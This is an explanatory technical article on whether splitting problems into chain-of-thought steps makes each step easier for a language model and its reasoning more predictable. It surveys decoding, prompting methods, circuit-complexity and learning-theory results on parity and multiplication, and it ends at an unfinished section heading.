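# Does breaking a problem into steps make each step easier and a language model's reasoning more predictable?

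## The claim and its parts

A large language model is a computer program that continues text using patterns learned from a very large amount of writing. When people use one to answer questions that take some working out, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles or programming, they commonly have it write intermediate steps before the answer, and many recent models do so without being asked. People expect each step to be easier for the model than the whole problem, and they expect easier steps to make its reasoning more predictable. Both expectations are plausible to anyone who has multiplied on paper, but they combine several separate claims about language models, and evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the others.

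### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. A model's context is the text it has when it produces its next token. The context begins with the prompt, which is the user's question plus any instructions or examples. From the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the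 model produces a token that marks the end.

Written steps could matter because of this loop. The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of successive operations to produce each token. A model that answers directly, without writing any reasoning first, has only those operations to work with. If it writes an intermediate result first, that result, right or wrong, joins the context, and later passes through the network can reuse it. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* compares this to adding two 20-digit numbers with pencil and paper, which people do in steps rather than all at once.

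Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so in the toy case it picks "all" 44% of the time and "the" 33%. Most systems sample, because greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally likely.

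Sampling makes two runs on the same question differ. If one run draws "all" and another draws "the", their contexts then differ, and so do the probabilities of every later token. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it, so a single early draw can lead to a quite different text.

In theory, greedy decoding removes this variation. According to a footnote in the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, it does not quite do so for models that run at large scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server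 handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, the small difference may change which one the model picks.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

To multiply 47 by 36, one can work out 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, and add the two to get 1,692. This is a decomposition, which splits a problem into sub-problems whose answers combine to solve the original problem. A step is one unit of a decomposition, and this one has three.

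The calculation of 47 × 36 can be split into more or fewer than three steps. Someone who finds 47 × 30 too much at once can work out 47 × 3 = 141 and append a zero. They can also split 47 × 6 into 40 × 6 = 240 and 7 × 6 = 42, add the two results, and then do the final sum in four columns of digits. The same calculation now takes nine steps. Someone who already knows the answer needs only one. Another way to split the problem is to use round numbers, calculating 50 × 36 = 1,800 and subtracting 3 × 36 = 108.

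Researchers divide solutions into steps in different ways. *DISC* (2025), which presents a method for dividing up solutions, counts any unbroken run of tokens as a step and measures its size in tokens or characters. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) first split solutions at the ends of sentences, then used a language model to group the sentences into logical steps. The choice can change the number of steps substantially. In one worked example from the early literature, four short sentences establish that 9 computers plus 5 more on each of 4 days makes 29, while a shorter version does the same arithmetic in two. Splitting by sentence would give the first solution twice as many steps as the second. A statement such as "shorter steps are easier" therefore means little unless its author says who divided the solutions into steps and how.

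### Four things that go by the name of decomposition

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method and is the source of the terser and longer solutions just mentioned. A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. The researchers, at Google, put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and then added the new question. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight such examples by hand. The model needs no further training. A simpler variant replaces the examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step". Either way, the model chooses the steps and carries them out in the same stretch of text. It doesn't have to split the problem in any particular way, or at all. *The Prompt Report* (2024),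 a survey of prompting methods, treats decomposition as a separate family of techniques but notes that chains of thought often break a problem down anyway.

Least-to-most prompting explicitly splits a problem into sub-questions. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to handle problems harder than the examples in the prompt. The name comes from educational psychology, where it refers to a graded series of prompts that helps a student learn a skill. In the first stage, the model receives example problems with their lists of sub-questions and produces a list for the new problem. In the second, it answers the sub-questions in order, and the program adds each answer to the prompt before posing the next one. The original question comes last. For 47 × 36, the list might be "What is 47 × 30?" and "What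 is 47 × 6?", and the model would be given the original question only once 1,410 and 282 were already in its context. For some tasks, the two stages fit into a single prompt, and the method then looks much like a chain of thought that opens with a plan.

A third approach splits the pieces among separate model calls, each with its own prompt. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses one prompt to choose the next sub-task and pass it to a handler, which may be another prompt or an ordinary program such as a calculator.

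The oldest of the four approaches trains the model on worked steps. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017) assembled 100,000 algebra questions with answers and written rationales, which reach each answer "through a series of small steps". In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write their working into a "scratchpad". Their training text for 29 + 57 shows that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and finally states 86. At test time, the model is given only the question and has to produce both the working and the answer.

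Newer systems do not fit neatly into these categories. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In this training, the model produces attempts, a program scores them, and the model is adjusted to make the kinds of text that scored well more probable. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced one such model, o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a detailed recipe. For the first version, R1-Zero, the training program drew 16 attempts at each question and compared each attempt's reward with the group average. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning sat between the required markers, but not on what the reasoning contained. During training, the model began to write longer chains, in which it checked earlier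 work and changed its approach. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example chains and further rounds of training, so R1 partly belongs with the models that learned from worked steps.

Nobody needs to give a reasoning model the steps or even ask it to break a problem down. If its chain of thought contains a decomposition, that is because text of that kind tended to end in rewarded answers during training. The reward does not measure whether the steps are small or easy, or whether the answer depended on them.

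### Five premises

The developers of these methods describe the assumption in different ways. Wei and colleagues start from how a person solves a word problem, by splitting it into intermediate steps and solving each before answering. They add that for a model this means "additional computation can be allocated to problems that require more reasoning steps". Zhou and colleagues describe turning a complex problem into a list of easier sub-problems. In *On the Empirical Complexity of Reasoning and Planning in LLMs*, Kang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write more technically that decomposition yields "a sequence of steps with low sample complexity", meaning steps that a learner can pick up from few examples. OpenAI wrote that o1 "learns to break down tricky steps into simpler ones". Nye and colleagues hoped that writing results down would also keep small errors from building up, because it replaces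 numbers inside the network, which can drift, with definite digits.

The claim that reasoning will become more predictable is a further inference, not explicit in any of these statements. If a step is easy, there should be little uncertainty about what the model will write next, so its runs should resemble one another. With this inference included, the assumption has five premises.

1. The pieces are easier than the whole. Each step is less difficult for the model than the original problem, by some stated measure of difficulty.
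2. The model can find the pieces. Left to itself, it produces a split that leads to the answer.
3. Easy steps join into a reliable whole. A model that usually gets each step right also usually gets the final answer right.
4. The path varies less. The reasoning path, the particular sequence of steps written in one run, differs less from run to run than it would without the split.
5. The written steps produce the answer. The model arrives at its answer through the steps on the page.

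The first two parts of the claim are separate in the analysis by Kang and colleagues, who describe reasoning as a series of moves. A policy selects each move, such as multiplying 47 by 30, and a transition function works out the result, 1,410. If a model splits 47 × 36 into 47 × 3 and 47 × 6, treating the 3 as 3 instead of 30, it can correctly compute 141 and 282 and add them to get 423. Each step is easy and done correctly, but the answer is wrong because the split was wrong. A correct split can also leave a step that is hard. A large number that is the product of two primes can be factored by finding one prime and then dividing by it, but finding that prime is nearly all of the difficulty.

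Even with a good split and easy pieces, a model can combine the results incorrectly. It might produce 1,410 and 282, then misalign the columns and add 2,820 instead of 282, arriving at 4,230. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) give splitting, solving and merging separate success rates, which allows for this kind of failure. They also point out that when a model nearly always solves a problem directly, there is little accuracy left to gain, while splitting and merging add new chances of error. They therefore expect decomposition to improve accuracy only above a certain level of difficulty.

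Predictability is separate from how easy each step is. To work out 47 × 36, a model might add 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 on one run, subtract 3 × 36 from 50 × 36 on another, and add 40 × 36 and 7 × 36 on a third. Every step is easy and every run ends at 1,692, so the answer is predictable even though the path varies. A model that always computes 47 × 3 instead of 47 × 30 will follow the same path on every run and get the wrong answer, 423. Lowering the temperature also makes the path more predictable without making any step easier.

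The last premise can fail even when every written step is correct. If 47 × 36 = 1,692 appeared often enough in a model's training data, the model might give that answer whatever it wrote beforehand. Its three lines of working would then be correct but would have no effect on the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues described the chain as "an interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but they left open how to give a full account of the computation behind that behaviour. A faithful chain can still contain mistakes. If a model writes 272 instead of 282 for 47 × 6 and then adds it to 1,410, the written steps produce the wrong answer, 1,682.

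## What makes a single step easy or hard

Whether the steps of a problem are easier than the whole depends on the measure of difficulty. Research on language models uses at least four, and they can give different results for the same step.

Serial work is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. To calculate 47 × 36, two people could work out 47 × 30 and 47 × 6 at the same time, but the addition needs both products. The calculation has three operations, but its serial work is two.

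Joint dependence is the number of earlier values needed together to determine the result. It can be much smaller than the number of values one might have to check. For example, finding out whether a thousand switches are all on may require checking every one, but a single switch that is off is enough to show that they aren't. Finding out whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, a problem called parity, always requires knowing the state of all thousand.

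A third measure is the number of plausible options, which is two for a yes-or-no answer and ten for a decimal digit. The fourth is the error rate, the share of attempts in which a particular model gets the step wrong. Unlike serial work and joint dependence, the error rate depends on both the model and the task, and it can only be measured by running the model.

A step can be easy even when it has many options, or very hard when it has few. A model asked for any prime number below 100 has 25 correct options and is unlikely to go wrong. But suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks where one of them ended up. There are only five possible answers, yet when Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on a task of this kind, most of those that had to answer at once were right about 20%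 of the time, no better than guessing. Parity has only two possible answers and needs little serial work, but transformers learn it badly on long inputs.

### How much work fits in before the next token

Serial work has the most developed theory of the four factors, because a transformer's fixed number of layers directly limits how much of it the model can do, no matter how many operations each layer does in parallel.

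Theorists study this kind of computation with circuits. A circuit passes a row of zeros and ones through gates. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, a NOT gate reverses its single input, and a majority gate gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates is the circuit's size, and the length of the longest path from input to output is its depth. Gates that don't need each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to serial work and size to total work.

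TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at one fixed depth for inputs of any length, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A large enough crowd could finish any of these problems in a fixed number of rounds. For example, a crowd can find the middle one of 99 different numbers in three rounds. In the first round, 4,851 people compare one pair each. In the second, 99 people each take one number and use those results to count how many others it is larger than. In the third, someone picks the number that is larger than exactly 49 others. With 999 numbers, the crowd would have to be about a hundred times larger, but it would still need only three rounds.

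A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0, provided that the number of digits in its internal arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of such results, describes the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation inside a layer and joins the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit has a fixed depth. It needs majority gates because attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its context, takes averages. Real networks do their arithmetic with a fixed 16 or 32 bits. For fixed precision, Li and colleagues proved a tighter limit, the class AC0, which has no majority gates, so such a network cannot count reliably once the input is long enough.

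Tracking the five cups appears to lie outside TC0. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, speeds up the tracking, but the number of rounds still grows, from about 10 for 1,000 shuffles to about 20 for a million. Most theorists believe that no method with a fixed number of rounds exists, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still unknown whether TC0 is any smaller than P, the class of all problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Nearly every claim that a model cannot solve some problem by answering directly rests on this kind of conjecture.

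Estimates of how serial a problem is can also change. In bipartite matching, people in two groups must each be paired with a willing partner from the other group. For decades nobody knew a fast parallel method that did not rely on chance. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Bipartite matching is in NC!* that five researchers had published one in June 2026. The number of rounds it needs still grows, though slowly, with the number of people, so the result does not place the problem in TC0, but it removes a candidate for work that has to be done in sequence.

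The fixed amount of computation a model can do without writing out steps can still be large. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. According to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a Google model, on inputs of 256k tokens, though the trained model may use far less. The theory's limits apply as problems grow, and with a bound this high, the theory gives no reason to expect that a problem as short as 47 × 36 needs any written steps.

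### What written steps add

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any circuit of T gates if it writes T steps. Their construction computes one gate per step. Attention fetches the values of the gate's inputs from the context, the rest of the layer computes the gate's output, and the transformer writes that output as its next token.

Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and one gate reverses the first input while a second gate combines the result with the second input by AND. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the transformer first writes 1, the reverse of the first input. It then reads that 1 and the second input, also 1, and writes 1 as the answer. Each step computes only one gate, and this would be true even for a circuit a million gates deep, because the transformer can read earlier results from the context instead of using its layers to recompute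 them.

The argument requires that the tokens contain results. Wei and colleagues had models write dots instead of a solution, one for each token the solution would have needed, and the models did no better than when they answered directly. Li and colleagues use this requirement to explain that finding.

How much a transformer gains from intermediate steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows what it gains at each rate of growth.

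| Steps written | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0, such as finding a median |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one reading of the input, such as tracking the cups |
| About n² | 1,000,000 | Whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
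| Any fixed power of n | – | Exactly the problems in P |

Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. Li and colleagues proved, for certain kinds of internal arithmetic, that a chain of that length never lets a transformer do more than it could without one. If each step writes a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. A circuit can contain a separate part for each possible chain, run all the parts at once, and keep the answer from the one chain whose tokens all match what the transformer would have written. A circuit of fixed depth can therefore do the work of all ten steps in parallel. With 1,000 steps, the number of possible chains has 302 digits, which is too many for a circuit to contain a part for each.

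In theory, then, a short list of intermediate results does little for a long problem. However, the table describes growth and does not show how much ten steps might help with a question of ordinary length.

Li and colleagues also tested the argument by training small transformers from scratch. A network trained on worked solutions gets more information about the task than one trained only on questions and answers, and might do better for that reason alone. To rule this out, they trained some networks with what they called hints. These networks had to predict the same intermediate results during training, but never had those results in their context.

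Chains of thought beat hints by a wide margin, especially in networks with few layers, on three tasks that theorists believe to be serial: the shuffling task, repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a prime, and evaluating a random circuit. A shallow circuit can do the fourth task, which is to add up a list of numbers and keep the remainder after division by 7. Networks with few layers handled fairly long lists on this task with hints alone. These results mostly match what the serial-work argument predicts, but written steps still helped with the additions, especially on long lists, even though serial work should not have been the obstacle there.

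### How long the chain has to be

The results so far are mostly about how many steps are enough. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how many are necessary. For parity, multiplication, finding the median, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the size of the problem.

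When two N-digit binary numbers are multiplied, the rightmost digits of the product depend on only a few digits of the original numbers, but the middle digits depend on nearly all of them. Amiri and colleagues proved that a transformer cannot produce the middle digit with a chain whose length grows more slowly than N. If the chain were that short, one could fix a small share of the input digits so that the transformer would write the same answer whatever the remaining digits were. This is not a problem when the question is whether all the digits are 1, because a single 0 settles it. But fixing a small share of the digits does not determine the middle digit of a product, so a transformer with such a short chain must sometimes be wrong.

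The method taught in school for multiplying two N-digit numbers takes about N² steps. Amiri and colleagues found a chain that needs only about N log N, which is close to the minimum they had proved. They trained small two-layer transformers on binary numbers of up to 16 digits, and the networks succeeded at every length with this chain but failed to generalise without it. In another test, a transformer trained to write out 12-digit products directly was much less accurate on the middle digits, even when it got both ends right. The error rate here matches joint dependence rather than the number of options, which is the same for every digit.

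The proofs cover a simplified transformer in which each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer) reads exactly one position instead of blending many, as ordinary attention does. Such a head cannot take an average, which is why Amiri and colleagues can prove that a median needs a long chain even though the problem lies in TC0. The bounds are also for the worst case, so typical inputs may need shorter chains. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic transformer could learn to use much shorter chains.

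Some evidence suggests that the bounds don't come only from the simplification. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses a different model, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later parts of a text, and also finds that the number of tokens must grow in proportion to the input for route-finding and two other problems. One of the other two is deciding which of two symbols appears more often, which a TC0 circuit does with a single gate. Amiri and colleagues also tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, and found that their chains for parity and multiplication grew at least in proportion to the length of the problem.

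### Less work per step, but not less in total

Breaking a problem into steps divides the work into portions small enough to do between one token and the next, but the work still has to be done. Xu and Sato (2026) illustrate this in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* by comparing a chain of thought with a design that feeds the network's internal state back into it several times without writing any tokens. They prove that a chain of thought can carry out a computation in a number of steps proportional to the computation's size, which is the number of operations in it. A large enough network of the second design needs only as many rounds as the computation's depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations that each depend on the one before.

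Adding 1,024 numbers two at a time takes 1,023 additions in any order. If all the pairs are added at once, then all the pairs of results, and so on, the calculation takes 10 rounds. A model that writes one sum per step has only a tiny calculation to do at each step, but it still has to write all 1,023 sums.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, can imitate t written steps on an input of length n in a time of roughly t² + n². A problem that takes every computer a long time therefore needs a chain of thought with many steps. If the fastest possible method for a problem takes a time of n⁶, a chain that solves it needs at least about n³ steps, and about n⁶ are enough.

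In practice, writing out the steps to make each one easier usually takes more computation in total. After the model has read the question, a direct answer of one token takes a single pass through the network, and writing a chain of 1,000 tokens first adds 1,000 passes. Whether the whole calculation is more likely to succeed depends on how errors accumulate, which none of these theorems cover because they assume that the transformer carries out every step perfectly.

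### Problems with no short chain

As the last row of the table shows, if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem in P and no others. (Li and colleagues get a larger class, but only because they allow a different network for each input length.) For a problem outside P, every complete chain either needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length or contains a step that the transformer cannot do.

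3-SAT is the standard example of a problem that most theorists believe is outside P. It gives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and asks whether any assignment of yes and no meets them all. Each condition lists three requirements, such as "A is yes" or "B is no", and is met if at least one of them holds. Checking one assignment is easy, since a model can go through the conditions one by one. But 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments, and a chain that tried them all would be too long to finish in practice. A much shorter chain would write down a correct assignment and then check it. Nearly all of the difficulty would then be in the first step, as with factoring a large number.

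Recent progress has moved this limit only a little. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption known as the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI then published a proof that it is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a specialist's post on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that the new method's running time grows more slowly than exponentially but faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the method amounts to trying every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

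Nobody has proved that 3-SAT lies outside P. A proof would settle whether P equals NP. In November, after AI systems had proved a related conjecture in algebra, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that the two differ at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The limit also applies only to the hardest inputs of each length. Many individual 3-SAT problems have a feature that makes them easy, and a model that spots it may need only a few steps.

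### Being able to express a solution and being able to learn it

Most of these theorems are about what a transformer could do if someone chose its weights, the numbers inside it, by hand. In their proof, Li and colleagues write the circuit's wiring directly into the codes that mark each position in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. Real networks get their weights from training, which may never find the ones these proofs describe. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that connecting the formal results with the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge.

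The objection weakens the positive results more than the limits on direct answers. If no choice of weights can solve a problem, no amount of training will help, so those limits also apply to trained models, as far as the assumptions about precision and the unproved conjectures hold. But the existence of a suitable chain of T steps is no evidence that a given model will produce it, or that it will get each step right if it does.

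Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, so the need for serial work doesn't explain why a transformer would need written steps for them. Trained transformers still benefit from the steps. Amiri and colleagues had networks find the median of lists of up to 99 numbers by writing out the lower half in order, up to the middle number. The networks succeeded at every length when they wrote the full sequence, but some failed when they wrote only every second number, so that each step had to advance two places in the sorted order.

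## Why small steps are easier to learn

Learning theory suggests why written steps help even on parity, where serial work is not the obstacle. It measures a step's difficulty by how many examples and how much training a network needs to get it right. By this measure, a whole problem can be exponentially harder than its individual steps.

### One rule about eight bits, or seven rules about two

Most of the proofs use a version of parity in which only some of the bits count, and the learner does not know which. Suppose an input has 16 bits, and the relevant bits are at positions 1, 4, 5, 7, 10, 11, 13 and 16. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those eight bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the input 1011 0010 1100 1011, the relevant bits are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Six of them are 1, so the answer is 0. The learner sees many inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers for new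 inputs.

There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions out of 16, and a learner gets no sign when it is close to the right choice. If it has found seven of the eight positions, the remaining bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that bit determines the answer. The learner's predictions are therefore right half the time, the same as guessing.

The same parity can also be worked out in pairs. The relevant bits, taken two at a time, have parities 0, 1, 1 and 0. Pairing those results gives parities 1 and 1, and the parity of these two is 0, the same answer as before. The calculation is a tree of seven two-bit parities, with four at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top.

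If the training examples include all seven results, the learner faces seven small searches instead of one large one. The first result could depend on any of 120 pairs of positions. Later results can also depend on earlier ones, so they have more possible pairs, but the seven searches together cover only 1,211 pairs. The difference grows quickly with the length of the input. For 64 bits, half of them relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets but fewer than 100,000 pairs across all 31 steps.

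### Training with and without the intermediate answers

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by trying subsets one by one. A program calculates the gradient, which is the set of rates at which the average error would change as each weight increased, then moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Because two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The differences shrink as the number of possible subsets grows, so for long inputs even tiny arithmetic errors can obscure them.

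*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that intermediate answers make this task much easier to learn for a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads one token at a time. The inputs have d bits, half of which affect the answer. If the training text contains every result in the tree, the network can reach any desired accuracy after a number of weight updates that grows as a fixed power of d. If the text contains only the input and the answer, the error rate stays close to one half unless the number of updates grows exponentially with d.

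In their analysis, the resources needed to learn an output grow polynomially with the length of the text but exponentially with the number of earlier values the output depends on. Including the intermediate answers in the text reduces that number from d/2, where d is the input length, to two for each output, however long the input is.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a 2018 language model, on the same task. A transformer trained with the intermediate answers easily learned the 32-bit version, while one trained without them had learned nothing after more than two million training updates.

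Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extended the proof to a one-layer transformer. They write the two values of a bit as 1 and −1. When the attention mechanism averages two bits, the result is 1 or −1 if they match and 0 if they differ. A fixed function then maps 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, which gives the parity of the pair. The network only has to learn which two positions to attend to at each step. If it is given the correct intermediate answers during training, a single weight update, calculated from somewhat more than d² examples, is enough to find the right positions for every step.

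Kim and Suzuki proved that when a model trains without intermediate answers and the number of examples is exponential in d, no polynomial number of updates is enough. For smaller data sets, the proof rules out only certain polynomial numbers of updates, so it establishes a narrower gap. Both results allow the gradient to contain small errors chosen to hinder learning as much as possible.

Kim and Suzuki's experiments used 100,000 inputs of 64 bits, with up to 32 of them relevant. On the 32-bit parity, a network trained only on final answers made no progress. A second network, given the correct earlier results while learning each step, solved the problem. A third was also corrected at every step but had to build each step on its own earlier outputs. It improved on many of the steps but never on the final answer. Kim and Suzuki fixed this by adding a check that blocks later steps until the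 earlier ones produce informative outputs. The network then learned the tree of two-bit parities one level at a time, because each parity is easy to learn only if its two inputs are already correct.

Steps also seem to help when there is no hidden subset to find. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers the parity of all the bits, as in the question about the thousand switches. It derives a favourable guarantee for learning this parity with intermediate steps and a much weaker one for learning it without them. The weaker guarantee doesn't prove that learning fails without steps.

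### How the cost grows when steps are missing

In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the effect of leaving steps out. They define an order-r interaction as a result that depends jointly on r earlier values and is independent of any smaller subset of them. In the 16-bit example, each result at the bottom of the tree has order 2. A result on the middle level has order 4 if the network calculates it from the original bits, but order 2 if it can use the two results below. The final answer has order 8 without intermediate results and order 2 with them.

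The analysis uses a simplified one-layer transformer whose attention is spread evenly at the start of training. If m tokens come before the result, the part of the gradient that points to the relevant tokens is proportional to m⁻ʳ, while the noise from having only n examples is roughly 1/(m√n). The network can pick out the relevant tokens only if this signal is larger than the noise, so n has to grow in proportion to m²⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾, apart from a logarithmic factor.

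| Order | Strength of the signal | Examples needed | Increase in examples if m doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | m⁻² | about m² | 4 times |
| 4 | m⁻⁴ | about m⁶ | 64 times |
| 8 | m⁻⁸ | about m¹⁴ | 16,384 times |

These formulas describe how the number of examples grows and leave out constant factors, so they do not give actual counts. For m = 16, the order-4 formula gives almost 17 million, but only 65,536 different 16-bit inputs exist.

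In an experiment on 16-bit parity, the researchers replaced levels of the tree with latent tokens, which are internal vectors instead of readable text. As they replaced more levels, the training needed to reach full accuracy rose to 314,000 updates. When they added a second training objective that tied each latent token to the results it had replaced, the network never needed more than 33,400 updates. The network learned faster because it received information about the intermediate answers during training, and it did not have to write those answers out to benefit.

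### The hardest step sets the cost

Most of these results are only about parity. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) proved a more general result about in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. For a fixed number of steps, learning the whole task takes as many examples as learning its hardest step to a sufficiently high accuracy. Splitting the easy steps further therefore does not reduce the number of examples needed if the hardest step stays whole.

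One test of this used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each task was a sequence of simple operations on two integers, such as adding the second to the first. The model saw ten examples and had to apply the same operations to a new pair of numbers. It succeeded on 97% of tasks with one operation, and on 56% of tasks with eight operations when the result was shown after each. Two operations with no result shown between them were harder to learn than those eight, and the model succeeded on only 35% of these tasks.

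Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o parity problems with ten bits and 100 examples. Their intermediate step copied the relevant bits and set the others to zero, showing the model which bits mattered. With four relevant bits, the step raised the model's success rate from 54%, close to guessing, to 94%. When all ten bits were relevant, the success rate was 51% without the step and 50% with it. The step then just repeats the input, so the rest of the problem is as hard as before.

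### Steps that a model can skip

Some problems seem to need written steps far less than others. *Chain Of Thought Compression* explains the difference by the order of the interactions, which is the number of earlier items a step must combine. A chain of reasoning about the Louvre might go from the museum to Paris, then to France, and then to Europe. Each link depends on one earlier item, and so does a jump straight from the Louvre to Europe. The paper calls this problem reducible because skipping the middle steps doesn't raise the order. Parity and multi-step arithmetic are irreducible. If an intermediate result is missing, the next step has to combine all the inputs to that result, so the order rises with each level left out.

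The researchers looked for this difference in real questions by measuring how much a group of words in the question reveals about the answer beyond what any smaller group inside it reveals. Larger groups added little in StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, but more in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This evidence is rough because it relies on word statistics and the researchers sampled fewer of the larger groups. The mathematics problems also contained some simple correlations between questions and answers that a model could exploit without doing the reasoning.

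In a cleaner test, they trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters on stories they wrote around logical puzzles that have no such shortcuts. The model was right every time when it wrote out all the steps. Its accuracy fell to 78% when the steps were compressed into latent tokens, but rose to 95% when the training tied those tokens to the missing steps.

A model may eventually be able to solve an irreducible problem without writing out the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn hidden parity with written steps and then learn to solve it without them. The training text at first contains the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, of the first three, and so on. Training then removes these intermediate parities one at a time, starting with the first. By the time the network has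 to give the parity of three bits directly, it can already do so for two, so it only has to find one new position. After training, it gives the correct answer for every input in a single pass.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for networks with several layers in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, by removing a whole level of the tree at each stage. Learning the parity of eight bits this way takes three layers and three stages. In both proofs, the network needs written steps only during training, to find the right weights.

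Skipping the steps can make a network less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum. Many networks that had learned to skip the steps did well on inputs like those in training, but were much less likely to do well when the numbers came from a different distribution. Networks that still wrote the steps did as well, or nearly as well, on the unfamiliar numbers.

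### Familiar links instead of an unfamiliar jump

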